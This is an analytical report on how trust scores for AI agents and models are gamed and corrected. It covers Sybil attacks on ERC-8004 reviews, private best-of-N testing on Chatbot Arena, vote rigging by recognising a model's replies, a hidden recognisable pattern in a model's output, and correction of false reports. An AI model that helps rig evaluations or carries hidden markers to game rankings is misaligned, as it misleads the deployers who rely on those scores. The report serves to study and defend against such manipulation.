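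Zhang and colleagues proved that the money honest buyers could lose to attackers at any moment is at most the capacity of the cut. This loss includes unsettled payments and any further ones the system would allow. They then added up to 10,000 fake identities to a network based on Ethereum transactions and to an artificial one. Under two simple rules that score agents by the number or value of favourable reports, the possible loss rose in proportion to the number of fake identities. Under AgentValve, it stayed at the capacity of the cut. The proof already guarantees this result, so the test mainly checks the software and doesn't show how easily an attacker could get honest endorsements.

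The limit applies only at a given moment, so losses can add up over time. If buyers don't notice bad work before the deadline, the system restores the capacity and the attacker can use it again. An attacker can also raise the limit by behaving well for a while. Ten satisfactory jobs at $10 each would add $100 of direct endorsements, which the attacker could then exploit.

Malicious buyers can also destroy capacity between honest parties by routing payments through them and then leaving negative feedback. AgentValve limits this damage by restricting route length and requiring attackers to pay honest providers before they can route payments through honest parties. With routes of at most six links, an attacker who has paid honest providers $10 can destroy at most $50 of capacity between honest parties. An attacker can also tie up capacity by withholding feedback on payments until the deadline.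 Zhang and colleagues leave a full solution for future work.

This protection also blocks some honest buyers' payments. In the network based on Ethereum, which had 1,055 members and few links, 44 of 100 sample payments were impossible because there wasn't enough capacity between the two parties. The most generous settings allowed 50. In the denser artificial networks, nearly all payments went through when the system could split them between two routes of up to ten links each. AgentValve might therefore work well in a mature market, but it would refuse many payments in a young one.

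Approving a payment over a single direct link costs $0.04 to $0.21 on Ethereum, about three times as much as an ordinary transfer. Such payments would be common, since 87% of transfers in the Ethereum data followed an earlier one between the same two parties. The fee would be 4 to 21 times the median x402 payment of one cent, so AgentValve on Ethereum suits a $500 customs job much better than a one-cent data lookup.

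### What if the assumptions fail?

Both systems need a trustworthy starting point. AgentValve starts from trusted seeds, which its designers assume are honest. If an attacker took over a seed that had endorsements from honest parties with a total capacity of $500, those endorsements would become part of the cut, and a limit of $20 would rise to $520. The proof would still hold, but the limit would offer little protection.

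Anduin assumes that the attacker doesn't control any provider the buyer already pays. Suppose the attacker owns the tariff database in the earlier example, to which the freight company has paid $4. Each fake can pay $4 to the database and $4 to the attacker's customs agent, and the attacker gets all of it back except two transaction fees of about 1.7 cents each. Under the sum rule, each fake adds 4 to the agent's rating, so a thousand fakes would add 4,000 for about $34. Under the flow rule, the rating still couldn't exceed the freight company's past spending. The flow rule is therefore the safest if the assumption fails, even though it ranks worst.

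An attacker could meet this condition honestly by first selling a useful product. The freight company might have no complaints about the database and no reason to suspect that its owner also runs a careless customs agent.

The guarantee also counts money paid to honest providers as a loss to the attacker, even though the attacker gets a service in return. An attacker that needs the tariff database for its own business can route those payments through its fake identities and gain a rating at little extra cost. The figures in the table could therefore overstate some attackers' losses.

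Payment is also weak evidence of quality. A buyer may pay once, get a useless answer and never return, and 51% of buyer-provider pairs in Anduin's data had only one payment. The test measured whether Anduin predicted the next purchase, not whether the buyer was happy with it. If buyers began to follow the ratings, their purchases would make the ratings look more accurate, as with other self-confirming scores.

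Repeat business is better evidence. When Ramji and colleagues counted the different days on which a buyer paid a provider, the amplified rule's accuracy rose to 25.5%. An attacker would also need time to fake a long relationship, though the researchers couldn't express that cost in dollars. But repeat business doesn't show that the work is good if customers can't judge it. For example, an importer might use a careless customs agent for months before an audit revealed the errors.

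### Legal owners, deposits and entry fees

A registry can make identities harder to create instead of changing the scoring rule. The most direct way is to tie every agent to a verified person or company, as *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes. The registry could then count all of one owner's agents as a single reviewer, and an owner with a bad record couldn't start again under a new name. Whoever verifies the owners would essentially be the central authority that Douceur thought necessary.

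Binding agents to owners can't stop an owner from paying fifty real companies for reviews, and someone has to do the checking. Reid and colleagues describe open environments as public infrastructure with no central governing authority, and list agent identity standards among the gaps. If a registry accepted certificates from many authorities, an attacker could go to the most careless one, as in the DigiNotar case.

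The main drawbacks are barriers to newcomers and loss of privacy. A small developer without a registered company might have to wait for approval or might not qualify. Publishing owners' names would reveal which firms use which agents. A certifier could keep the names secret and disclose only whether two agents have the same owner, but it would still hold the full list, which somebody could steal or demand.

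A deposit works even when owners are anonymous. Each agent's owner puts down money and loses it if the agent cheats. Suppose an owner can make $50 by cheating through a fake identity and has a 30% chance of being caught. The deposit has to be more than $50/0.3, or about $167, to make cheating unprofitable. If the chance of being caught were 90%, $56 would be enough. Deposits therefore depend on good checking and a fair judge to decide who forfeits the money. Honest owners get their money back, but they need to have it upfront, so deposits favour rich newcomers over poor ones.

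An entry fee is simpler, because nobody has to decide who cheated. At $5 each, a thousand fake identities cost $5,000. But every honest newcomer also pays $5, the revenue from 500 sales at x402's median price. Instead of charging money, a registry could require a computing task or a CAPTCHA, both of which Traupman mentions as ways to stop attackers from registering hundreds of accounts automatically. A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software, so it makes less sense in a registry whose honest members are also software.

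AgentValve links the fee to what a newcomer could steal. A new provider that pays a nonrefundable $10 receives a $10 endorsement from a trusted seed. A thousand fake providers would pay $10,000 for $10,000 of capacity, so they couldn't profit from this first endorsement alone. An honest provider can use the endorsement to win its first customers and then grow through their feedback.

Rules that score members from a particular viewpoint need some way to get newcomers started. Stokkink shows that under a strict attack-proof model, nobody can begin if reputation starts at zero and members can earn it only by working. One workaround is to give some well-known members a reputation at the start. Anduin can't rate anything for a buyer that has never paid anyone, and it can't rate a new provider until another buyer risks buying from that provider. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers begin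 with a curated list, which brings back a central authority for their first purchase.

Anduin and AgentValve don't require legal names, but they still reduce privacy because both rely on public records of who pays whom. A competitor that learned which address belonged to the freight company could look up its suppliers, how much it paid them and when it stopped using them.

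## How reliable are the scores now published for AI agents and models?

The main working registry for AI agents, ERC-8004, doesn't build in any of these defences against fake identities. Xiong and colleagues were the first to study it on more than one blockchain, covering Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from launch to 13 May 2026. They concluded that ERC-8004's Reputation Registry, as it now operates, can't serve as a trust signal. Their evidence is strong, but their estimate of how many reviewers are fake is less certain.

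### What the registries contain

By mid-May the three blockchains held 173,473 registered agents and 155,300 feedback records.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| With a valid registration file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with any feedback | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
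| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |

Many registrations are copies. Of the 98,702 agents with a usable description, 49,187 share the same text about a trading agent. An agent can also receive ratings without offering anything. On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had no registration file, so nobody could have learned from the registry what they did or how to reach them.

### Do the ratings work as a trust signal?

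Xiong and colleagues set four conditions for an average rating to be a trust signal. The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale, a few dishonest reviewers must not be able to move the average far, each rating must come from real dealings with the agent, and manipulating the ratings must cost more than it can earn.

Even ratings with the same label can use different scales. On Ethereum, 19 records tagged "review" have a median of 4 and a maximum of 100, so some reviewers apparently scored out of 5 and others out of 100. Suppose two clients give the customs agent 5 out of 5 and a third gives it 90 out of 100. The average is 33, and a reader who assumed a 100-point scale would reject an agent that all three clients liked. On Base, 764 records have values above 100, and 730 of those are revenue figures.

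To see how easily reviewers can move an average, suppose an agent has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*, and someone adds *k* ratings of 100. The new mean is (*nm* + 100*k*)/(*n* + *k*). Setting this equal to a target *t* gives

*k* = *n*(*t* − *m*)/(100 − *t*).

If the customs agent has 20 honest ratings averaging 60, its owner needs 20 × 30/10 = 60 top ratings to raise the average to 90. The median fee for posting a rating is $0.0027 on Base and $0.055 on Ethereum, so all 60 would cost about $0.16 on Base or $3.30 on Ethereum. Most agents are much easier to promote because they have so few ratings. An agent with a single rating of 80 needs just one rating of 100 to reach 90. According to Xiong and colleagues, one top rating is enough for the median agent on all three blockchains.

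The owner can also use ratings above 100, because the contract accepts values up to a 1 followed by 38 zeros. A single rating of 690 would lift the customs agent's average from 60 to 90. A competitor can lower an agent's average with a large negative rating. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 records averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero.

Almost no reviewer offers evidence of having used the agent. On Ethereum, 98.7% of feedback records have neither proof of payment nor a task number, as do 99.3% on Base and 100% on BNB Smart Chain. Some reviewers may have used the agent without saying so, so Xiong and colleagues checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever paid anyone with the kind of USDC payment that x402 uses. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the feedback. Reviewers could have used free services or paid in other ways, but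 the result makes it unlikely that most were paying customers.

Manipulation is also cheap compared with the money involved. Among agents on Base with traceable payments, the median had received $0.70, which is 259 times the cost of one rating. The fee is therefore no real obstacle, but it is unclear whether manipulation is profitable because nobody knows how much extra business a higher rating brings.

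All these results concern the plain average of every rating, and the standard includes a warning against using that average. A deployer that counts only reviewers it already trusts would avoid most of these problems. But Xiong and colleagues point out that the systems for rating reviewers, which the standard relies on others to build, don't exist yet.

### Who counts as a fake reviewer?

The contract blocks self-reviews only by comparing addresses, so an agent's owner can review the agent from a new wallet. That wallet needs currency to pay its first fee, and the ledger records the sender. Xiong and colleagues grouped reviewers whose first funds came from the same source, directly or through other wallets, and flagged the groups as coordinated.

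| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median effect of flagged reviews on the score, where other reviews remain | +11.0 points | −9.1 points | −0.2 points |

This method can wrongly link strangers who share a funder. A cryptocurrency exchange may pay thousands of customers from one account, so two people who fund new wallets from the same exchange could look like a single operator. Tracing funds back through several wallets makes such accidental links more likely. The researchers excluded funders that are smart contracts (programs on the blockchain), treating them as infrastructure, but they describe no similar exception for exchanges. A company that sends its users a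 little currency for fees would cause the same problem if it paid from an ordinary account.

The few reviews that cite a payment add to this doubt. On Base, 770 records declare a payment, and flagged reviewers wrote 713 of them (92.6%), the same share as among records without evidence. Xiong and colleagues take this to mean that the declarations are worthless, since nobody checks them. However, 669 of the 770 refer to payments that really took place, so flagged reviewers wrote at least 612 reviews that cite a real payment. These reviewers may have copied the references from other people's payments, or owners may have paid their own agents, but some could also be real customers whom the method flagged by mistake. Checking whether each reviewer's address matched the payer's would at least show which references were copied.

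The method also misses some operators. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the wallets never made another transaction. This looks like an obvious campaign, but the method doesn't flag wallets funded by a smart contract. An attacker could also avoid detection by funding each wallet from a different source.

For the largest groups of reviewers, behaviour is better evidence than funding that they aren't independent. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 records, about three quarters of all feedback there. On their busiest day they posted 6,295, or one every four to five minutes for each reviewer. Nearly three quarters of their scores were exactly 70. This pattern shows that the wallets weren't 20 separate clients forming their own opinions.

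Coordinated reviews raised scores on Ethereum, especially for agents that offered a service, whose median gain was 15.9 points. They lowered scores on BNB Smart Chain and barely changed them on Base. Some of this activity may be automated testing or an attempt to make the registry look busy.

### A later count that doesn't fit

TrustAgent's *Most ERC-8004 reputation is manufactured* (2026) reports 374,082 feedback records on Base as of 28 July 2026, three times as many as in May. One agent had 280,882 of them, from 62 addresses. About 90% of all reviewers had rated only one agent. The paper includes the script used for the count, but TrustAgent sells trust scores for agents, so it benefits if customers distrust the raw ratings.

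The two counts are hard to reconcile. In May no agent had more than 1,552 records, so all the agents except that one must have had at least 121,000 between them. In TrustAgent's count they had only 93,200, even though the blockchain doesn't delete records. At least one count must be incomplete, or the two must use different definitions of a record.

TrustAgent also looked for coordinated reviewers in a random sample of 150 agents and flagged 8.8% of their 498 records, compared with 92.6% in the earlier study by Xiong and colleagues. TrustAgent attributes the gap to a few huge campaigns that dominate the total, while the typical agent has two ordinary reviews. That can't be the whole explanation, because the earlier study also found that flagged reviewers had rated 96.2% of the rated agents on Base. If that were still true in July, a random sample of agents would have contained many more flagged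 reviews. Both studies group reviewers by first funder, so the difference probably lies in how they apply the rule, such as how far back they trace the money. The share of fake reviews on Base is therefore very uncertain, although both studies found large campaigns.

Other publications repeat the earlier figures without adding evidence. Zhang and colleagues cite them as a reason for building AgentValve, and *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites them in a survey of payment systems.

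### What would fix the registry?

Xiong and colleagues recommend that the standard define a test of whether an agent is live, so that search tools can hide placeholders. They also recommend that each tag have a fixed unit and range, and that the contract reject values outside that range. One modified version of the code already limits feedback to values from 0 to 100.

They also want the registry to offer a safer summary than the mean, such as a median, and to limit how much each reviewer can contribute to it. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. But a median helps mainly against extreme values. Suppose the customs agent's 20 honest ratings are all below 90 and the contract caps ratings at 100. The owner would need 60 fake top ratings to raise the mean to 90, but at most 21 to raise the median above 90. Submitting 21 ratings from separate wallets would cost about six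 cents in fees on Base.

The proposed limit on each funder would do more to stop this, because the registry would count all wallets funded from the same source as one reviewer. TrustAgent already gives each such group a single vote. The limit has the same drawback as the measurements. If 30 honest clients all bought their first currency at one exchange, they would share one vote, while an attacker with five separate sources of funds would have five.

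Xiong and colleagues also recommend requiring each review to refer to a payment or task that others can verify, and making influence more expensive as the value at stake rises, for instance by requiring deposits from reviewers. If the registry can't require such evidence at first, it should at least show how many reviews have it. They haven't built or tested any of these changes.

They also advise against carrying reputation from one blockchain to another until each registry is more secure. They warn that manipulation would otherwise spread from the weakest registry to the rest.

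### Choosing the best of many scores

Deployers also use public scores to choose the models inside their agents. One of the best-known sources is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, which started in 2023. A user enters a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from match results. A 100-point lead means that users prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time. The ratings measure how much people like a model's replies, which is only part of what a deployer needs to know before relying on the model.

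*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these comparisons, involving 243 models. It found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and then published only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google tested ten in the same period.

Choosing the best of several scores raises the result even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, which is roughly what Arena's published margins of error imply. The best of two identical versions would score about 6 points too high on average, the best of ten about 15 points, and the best of 27 about 20.

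Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. They also simulated the gain from submitting multiple versions, but they report it as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another, so the simulation is a poor guide to the size of the gain.

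LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. LMArena also says that any provider could submit as many private versions as it liked, as long as there was capacity. Singh and colleagues saw no private models from academic labs and suspect that only some providers knew about the option. The researchers acknowledge that several of them work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

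A score can also be for a different model from the one deployers get. In April 2025, a special version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick appeared on the leaderboard. The site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized this version to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). They added the public version separately and changed their rules.

Arena's policy, updated in April (Arena, 2026), requires a provider to confirm in writing that the model it tests before release is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Arena also removes any model that isn't public within two weeks of its score. These rules help ensure that a score describes the released model, but they don't by themselves stop a provider from testing several versions and releasing the one with the luckiest score. To prevent that, Singh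 and colleagues proposed publishing every score permanently and limiting each provider to about three private versions at a time.

### Rigging the votes

Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, so that users can't favour one. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) showed that an attacker can often tell which model wrote a reply. For a chosen prompt, a simple program that counted the words in a reply could recognize a particular model about 95% of the time. The attacker could then vote for that model whenever it appeared.

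The researchers tested the attack on a copy of the leaderboard built from past votes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then in fifth place, needed 322 dishonest votes to move up one place and 3,127 to reach first. Low-ranked models were easier to move because they had fewer real votes, and 381 dishonest votes could move a model in 129th place up four places.

An attacker has to enter many prompts for each vote it casts, because the chosen model appears in only a small share of comparisons. Reaching first place took about 206,000 prompts. Without defences, the main expense would be about $440 to build the program that recognizes the model. If the site counted only votes on new prompts, preparing each prompt would cost about $2.20, or roughly $450,000 in total. A model's owner could avoid much of that cost by hiding a recognizable pattern in the model's replies.

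An attacker might need fewer votes than this. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) simulated an attacker who voted in every comparison, including those without the favoured model. Each model's rating depends on its opponents' ratings, so votes between two other models can also change its rank. In the simulation, hundreds of votes were enough to improve a model's position.

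Chatbot Arena already had bot detection and limits on how often a user could vote, and after working with the first group of researchers it began adding logins and CAPTCHAs. The researchers also tried to identify attackers by their voting patterns. An attacker who voted at random between other models was easy to spot, but one who followed the public ranking in those votes looked like an honest user. Publishing a slightly altered ranking exposed the second kind of attacker too, but also made the ranking less accurate.

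Both studies ran their attacks on copies of the leaderboard. In January 2025 its operators said they knew of no real attempt to rig the votes. The private testing that Singh and colleagues documented needed no fake votes.

### Stars, downloads and safety labels

Agents can also install skills, which are packages of instructions for doing a particular job. A deployer choosing between skills may have little information besides their popularity. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) covers two skill marketplaces, one that shows stars and another, ClawHub, that shows download counts. The study analysed popularity separately for each marketplace because stars and downloads measure different things.

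Star and download counts are weak evidence of a skill's quality. A user can star a skill without trying it, and an automated system can download the same skill hundreds of times. Skill authors could also inflate both counts with extra accounts or repeated downloads if a marketplace didn't filter them out. It is unclear how often this happens with agent skills.

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that the top 10% of skills on ClawHub received 46.93% of all downloads. Faked downloads could produce this concentration, but so could a few useful skills attracting most users, or a list sorted by popularity. Once Xiong and Zhang allowed for a skill's age and when its author had created it, neither downloads nor any other simple feature reliably predicted whether it would stay listed.

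Marketplaces also publish safety checks. ClawHub shows results from VirusTotal and the scanner SkillSpector, along with five checks by a language model. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) reports that the two scanners catch different kinds of risk. The risks that only SkillSpector flagged were more often specific to agents, such as overly broad instructions or exposed passwords.

Disagreement of this kind can be useful. If a skill's instructions are so vague that it sends private invoices to an outside address, one scanner may flag it while another, which looks for known viruses, passes it. Averaging the two results would turn a clear warning into a middling score. A deployer would do better to read each result separately and treat a pass as evidence only about the risks that the scanner looks for.

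### Has anyone measured a feedback loop?

These studies document manipulation and weak evidence, but none of them measures a loop between organizations that rely on each other's scores. To measure one, researchers would need to know which scores an organization read, what it decided, and what it then published. The ERC-8004 records contain only what was published. Xiong and colleagues leave the effect of manipulated scores on later decisions to future research.

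The records do show that agents rarely rate each other. OB-David (2026), in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, studied Ethereum up to 9 June 2026 and found a sparse network in which most feedback came from ordinary accounts. These accounts can belong to software as well as people, so some of the reviewers may have been agents that the study couldn't recognize. But there was little feedback to sustain a loop in any case, since only 1,652 of 34,338 agents had any reviewers, and 1,473 of those had just one.

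OB-David also found that more active agents had better reputations. Its explanation is that agents with more interactions have more chances to receive feedback. In a busier registry, the same pattern could be a sign that good scores attracted work, which then produced more good scores.

Scores on one blockchain don't seem to influence scores on another either. Xiong and colleagues found 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, and their scores on the two were practically unrelated (correlation 0.05). If reviewers on one were copying scores from the other, the correlation should have been higher. The test isn't very sensitive, because nearly all of these agents scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain. For the 28 agents with ratings on both Ethereum and Base, the correlation was 0.14, which could easily be chance.

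The closest thing to a measured feedback loop is within Arena. A model that appears in more comparisons gives its developer more examples of what users ask, and the developer can train on them. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. They also trained a small model on different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test built from similar prompts, but helped little on other tasks. A developer could therefore use exposure on the leaderboard to raise its model's score without making the model much better in general. But the study didn't establish that developers had trained on the data, or that a higher score brought a model more comparisons.

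A registry could measure the loop gain directly by raising the scores of some randomly chosen agents by 10 points and leaving similar agents alone. If, after one round of sharing, other organizations' published scores pushed the first group's scores up by another 2 points, the loop gain would be 0.2. The registry would have to run the trial where a wrong score could do little harm, and tell the participants about it afterwards.

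## What happens to a shared score when it is wrong or the agent has changed?

If a registry alters a score for a trial, the altered score can remain in participants' own systems even after the registry tells them about the change. The same problem arises whenever a published trust score turns out to be wrong or out of date, and the remedy depends on which it is.

| What happened | Is the old record true? | What would help |
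|---|---|---|
| A deployer made a mistake | No | The deployer withdraws the report, and so does everyone who copied it |
| A rival filed a false report | No | Someone other than the rival can remove it |
| The agent has a new model, new instructions, new tools or a new owner | It was true of the earlier agent | Readers can see when the change happened |
| The operator dropped a bad record and returned under a new name | Yes, but readers can't find it | Someone connects the two names, or readers distrust new names |

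Deleting a record makes sense if it was never true. If the agent has changed, the record is still useful evidence about the earlier version. And if an operator has taken a new name to hide its history, deleting its old record would only help it do so.

### How a false report outlives its withdrawal

Suppose deployer A sends the customs agent ten declarations on a day when the customs office's computers are faulty. The office rejects all ten, and A wrongly blames the agent and publishes a report of ten failures. B imports A's report and publishes it under its own name. C does the same with B's report. A fourth deployer, D, has seen the agent get 18 of 20 declarations right, which gives a score of 0.86 under the beta system. D adds all three reports to its own record.

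| | False failures in D's record | D's score for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reports | 0 | 0.86 |
| After A, B and C publish | 30 | 0.37 |
| After A withdraws its report | 20 | 0.45 |
| After A and B withdraw | 10 | 0.59 |
| After all three withdraw | 0 | 0.86 |

When A discovers its mistake and withdraws its report, the agent regains only 0.09 of the 0.50 it lost, even if D removes the report immediately. B may never hear of the withdrawal. C has never dealt with A, so it wouldn't know that a notice from A concerned C's report. If A looks the agent up again, it will find two other organizations reporting ten failures and may decide it was right the first time.

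Corrections also reach fewer readers because a deployer looks for scores before it decides whether to use an agent and has little reason to look again afterward. If it rejected the agent, it also won't get any first-hand evidence that the report was wrong.

Averaging makes corrections even harder. Suppose a score aggregator publishes 74, the average of four scores of 90 and organization A's score of 10, and A's score turns out to be wrong. If the aggregator kept all five scores, it can drop A's and publish 90. A reader who has only the 74 can't correct it without knowing how much weight A's score had. The corrected score would be 90 if A had a fifth of the weight, about 81 if it had a tenth, and 74 if the aggregator never used A's score.

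### Withdrawing a review on ERC-8004

Xiong and colleagues explain that when a client revokes a review on ERC-8004, the record stays, but the contract's built-in average leaves it out. A deployer that requests the average from the contract before each decision will get the corrected one, while a deployer that downloaded the reviews last month has to check for revocations itself. If B posted its copy of A's report as a separate review, A can't revoke that copy.

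In Ethereum's older draft, a revocation notice contains the agent's number, the client's address and the number of the review, but has no field for a reason. Readers therefore can't tell whether the client found a mistake or the agent's owner paid the client to withdraw an honest complaint. Because the revoked review stays visible, they can still see how often clients have withdrawn complaints about the agent.

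Only the party that filed a report can revoke it, and a rival that filed a false one has no reason to. The agent's owner can attach a response, but this doesn't change the average score. Xiong and colleagues found that the owners of 8.5% of the agents on Base had attached one, compared with almost none on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain.

Lowering a high average takes fewer ratings than building one. In the earlier example, the customs agent's owner needed 60 top ratings to raise the average of 20 honest ratings from 60 to 90. If the 20 ratings had averaged 90 instead, and the registry accepted only values from 0 to 100, a rival could lower the average to 60 with ten ratings of 0, for less than three cents on Base.

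There is little evidence of sabotage. Xiong and colleagues flagged some reviewers as coordinated, and these reviewers lowered the scores of 13 Ethereum agents by a median of 33.5 points. This could be sabotage, but none of the 13 agents listed a service, so a rival would have had little to gain from attacking them.

Honest complaints may also be too rare. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) notes that eBay users apparently hesitated to criticize others for fear of retaliation. After one sale went wrong, the seller sent the buyer a cheque for more than the purchase price and asked him not to leave a negative comment. If owners could easily get complaints removed, they could remove honest ones as well as false ones.

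### How credit bureaus handle disputes

American credit bureaus have long dealt with disputed records about people. Banks and other firms supply the records, bureaus compile them into reports, and lenders read the reports. Federal law requires both the bureaus and their suppliers to correct errors.

The U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* requires a bureau to investigate a disputed item free of charge within 30 days, or up to 45 if the person disputing it sends more information in that time. The bureau has five business days to pass the dispute on to the supplier. It has to correct or delete any item that is wrong or that it can't verify, so the person doesn't have to prove that the item is false.

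The law is also meant to keep deleted errors from coming back. A bureau may restore a deleted item only if the supplier certifies that it is complete and accurate, and the bureau must then tell the person. If the investigation doesn't settle the dispute, the person can add a short statement, and the bureau must note the dispute in later reports.

Lenders that have already read the report don't automatically hear about a correction. The person has to name the lenders and ask the bureau to notify them. This right covers anyone who received the report in the past six months, or in the past two years if it was for a job.

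The U.S. Code also requires suppliers to correct information they find to be wrong and to say when an item they report is disputed. If a bureau passes on a dispute and the supplier finds an error, the supplier has to tell every other nationwide bureau to which it gave the information. Under similar rules, A would have to notify B about the customs agent, but C would hear of the error only if B passed the correction on.

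These duties don't prevent errors. In a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) study, 1,001 people checked 2,968 of their credit reports with a researcher's help. One in four found an error that might affect their credit score, and one in five got a credit bureau to correct an error after disputing it. Slightly more than one in ten participants saw their score change. About one in 20 of all participants saw a change of more than 25 points, and one in 250 saw a change of more than 100. According to the FTC, 5% of consumers had errors that could make them pay more for products such as car loans.

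The true error rate could be higher or lower than these figures suggest. Bureaus have to delete items they can't verify, so some of the items they removed may have been true. But people have little reason to dispute errors in their favour. An agent's owner would have the same incentives, although it could use software to check the agent's scores every day.

### How email blocklists handle removal

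An email blocklist is a shared list of internet addresses that have sent spam. When a message arrives, the receiving mail server looks up the sender's address and usually rejects or filters the message if the address is on the list. Most servers store the result only briefly before checking the list again, so a removal often reaches them within hours.

Some email blocklist entries expire automatically. SpamCop removes an IP address about a day after the last report against it. Other lists require a removal request. Spamhaus, one of the largest operators, accepts these requests for its list of known spam sources only from the network provider, not the provider's customer. Providers also reassign addresses, so a new customer can inherit a listing that someone else caused.

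When mail servers look up each address on a live blocklist, corrections spread quickly, but the servers also depend on the list's operator. The Open Relay Database, one such list, closed in December 2006, but many mail servers kept querying it. In March 2008 it began to report every address as a source of spam, and those servers started rejecting legitimate mail.

| | US credit reports | Email blocklists | ERC-8004 reviews |
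|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a false entry from counting | The bureau | The list's operator | Only the author |
| Deadline for handling a dispute | 30 days, sometimes 45 | Depends on the operator | None |
| When a negative entry expires | Usually after 7 years, or 10 for a bankruptcy | Sometimes after a day | Never |
| How earlier readers learn of a correction | The person asks the bureau to tell them | They look the address up again | They check the registry again |

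### What duties exist for AI agent scores?

No duties comparable to the credit bureaus' seem to apply to AI agents' trust scores. The credit rules protect individual people, so an agent's owner can't use them to dispute the agent's score. The owner might be able to sue over a false statement that damaged its business, but would first have to find out who was behind an anonymous address. ERC-8004 lets clients revoke reviews and lets owners respond to them, but doesn't require either.

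Stronger rules exist only as proposals. Xiong and colleagues suggest that reviewers could put down a deposit and lose it if someone successfully disputes their review, which would make false reports more expensive. Somebody would still have to judge the disputes. Stone's SwarmScore and Hood's *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (2026) are Internet-Drafts by individuals, and nobody has to follow them.

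### When the agent changes

ERC-8004 records reviews under an agent's number, whichever version of the agent the client used. The owner can edit the agent's registration file at any time, but the file doesn't have to identify the model or instructions, and the version numbers in the example from Ethereum's older draft refer to communication protocols. A developer could therefore replace the model without changing the file.

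Even a change to an agent's file can go unnoticed. About 27% of agents on Base keep their file at an ordinary web address, where the owner can overwrite it without leaving a trace on the blockchain. Only 3.1% of agents on Base, 0.2% on Ethereum and almost none on BNB Smart Chain had a visible update more than a day after registration. The rest may be unchanged or abandoned, or their owners may have changed them in ways that the registry doesn't record.

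A registry could tie each score to a version by storing a digital fingerprint of the agent's model, instructions and tools. But each new version would then start with little or no evidence. Suppose the customs agent has got 216 of 240 declarations right when its developer replaces the model. The new version gets 60% right. The table shows how a deployer's score for the agent would change, depending on how much of the old record the deployer keeps.

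| Old evidence that the deployer keeps | Score just after the change | Standard deviation | Score after 20 more jobs, 12 of them successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 240 jobs | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| A quarter, equal to 60 jobs | 0.89 | 0.04 | 0.82 |
| The equivalent of 5 jobs | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.59 |

If a quarter of the old record is 60 jobs, keeping that quarter still gives the old version more weight than 20 new jobs. Reducing the record to the equivalent of five jobs gives the new version a reasonable starting score and lets the score fall quickly if the version is worse. If the deployer keeps nothing and the developer releases a new version every 20 jobs, the score will never rest on more than 20 jobs.

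Tying scores to versions could also lead a developer to delay a security fix to keep a good score, or to release a trivial update to escape a bad one. The registry could stop trivial updates from clearing a bad score by carrying over failures but not successes, but then a developer who had really fixed the agent would get no credit. It would be fairer to test the new version on the declarations that the old version got wrong, along with some new declarations in case the developer had tuned it to the old ones.

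### Expiry dates

An expiry date can limit the damage from old information even if nobody notices that the agent has changed, but it also removes good evidence. If an agent's workload is steady, counting only the last 90 days instead of a full year leaves about a quarter of the evidence and roughly doubles the typical error.

How long a negative record should count depends on how quickly new evidence arrives. SpamCop can remove an address from its blocklist after a day because an active spammer will soon generate new reports. Under the same rule, an AI customs agent that makes one disastrous error a year would have a clean record most of the time. Credit bureaus keep negative records much longer. The U.S. Code's *Requirements relating to information contained in consumer reports* sets a limit of ten years for bankruptcies and seven for paid tax liens. The copy on J. J. Keller's compliance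 site also shows a seven-year limit for most other negative items, except criminal convictions.

Expiry dates can also remove copies of a false report without anyone tracking them down, provided that the expiry period is counted from the original observation. Suppose reports last 90 days, and A publishes its false report on day 0. If B copies it on day 80 and starts a new 90-day period, B's report lasts until day 170. C could copy that on day 160 and keep the error in circulation until day 250. If each copy kept A's original date, all three reports would expire on day 90, even if A never discovered its mistake.

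### Buying a good record

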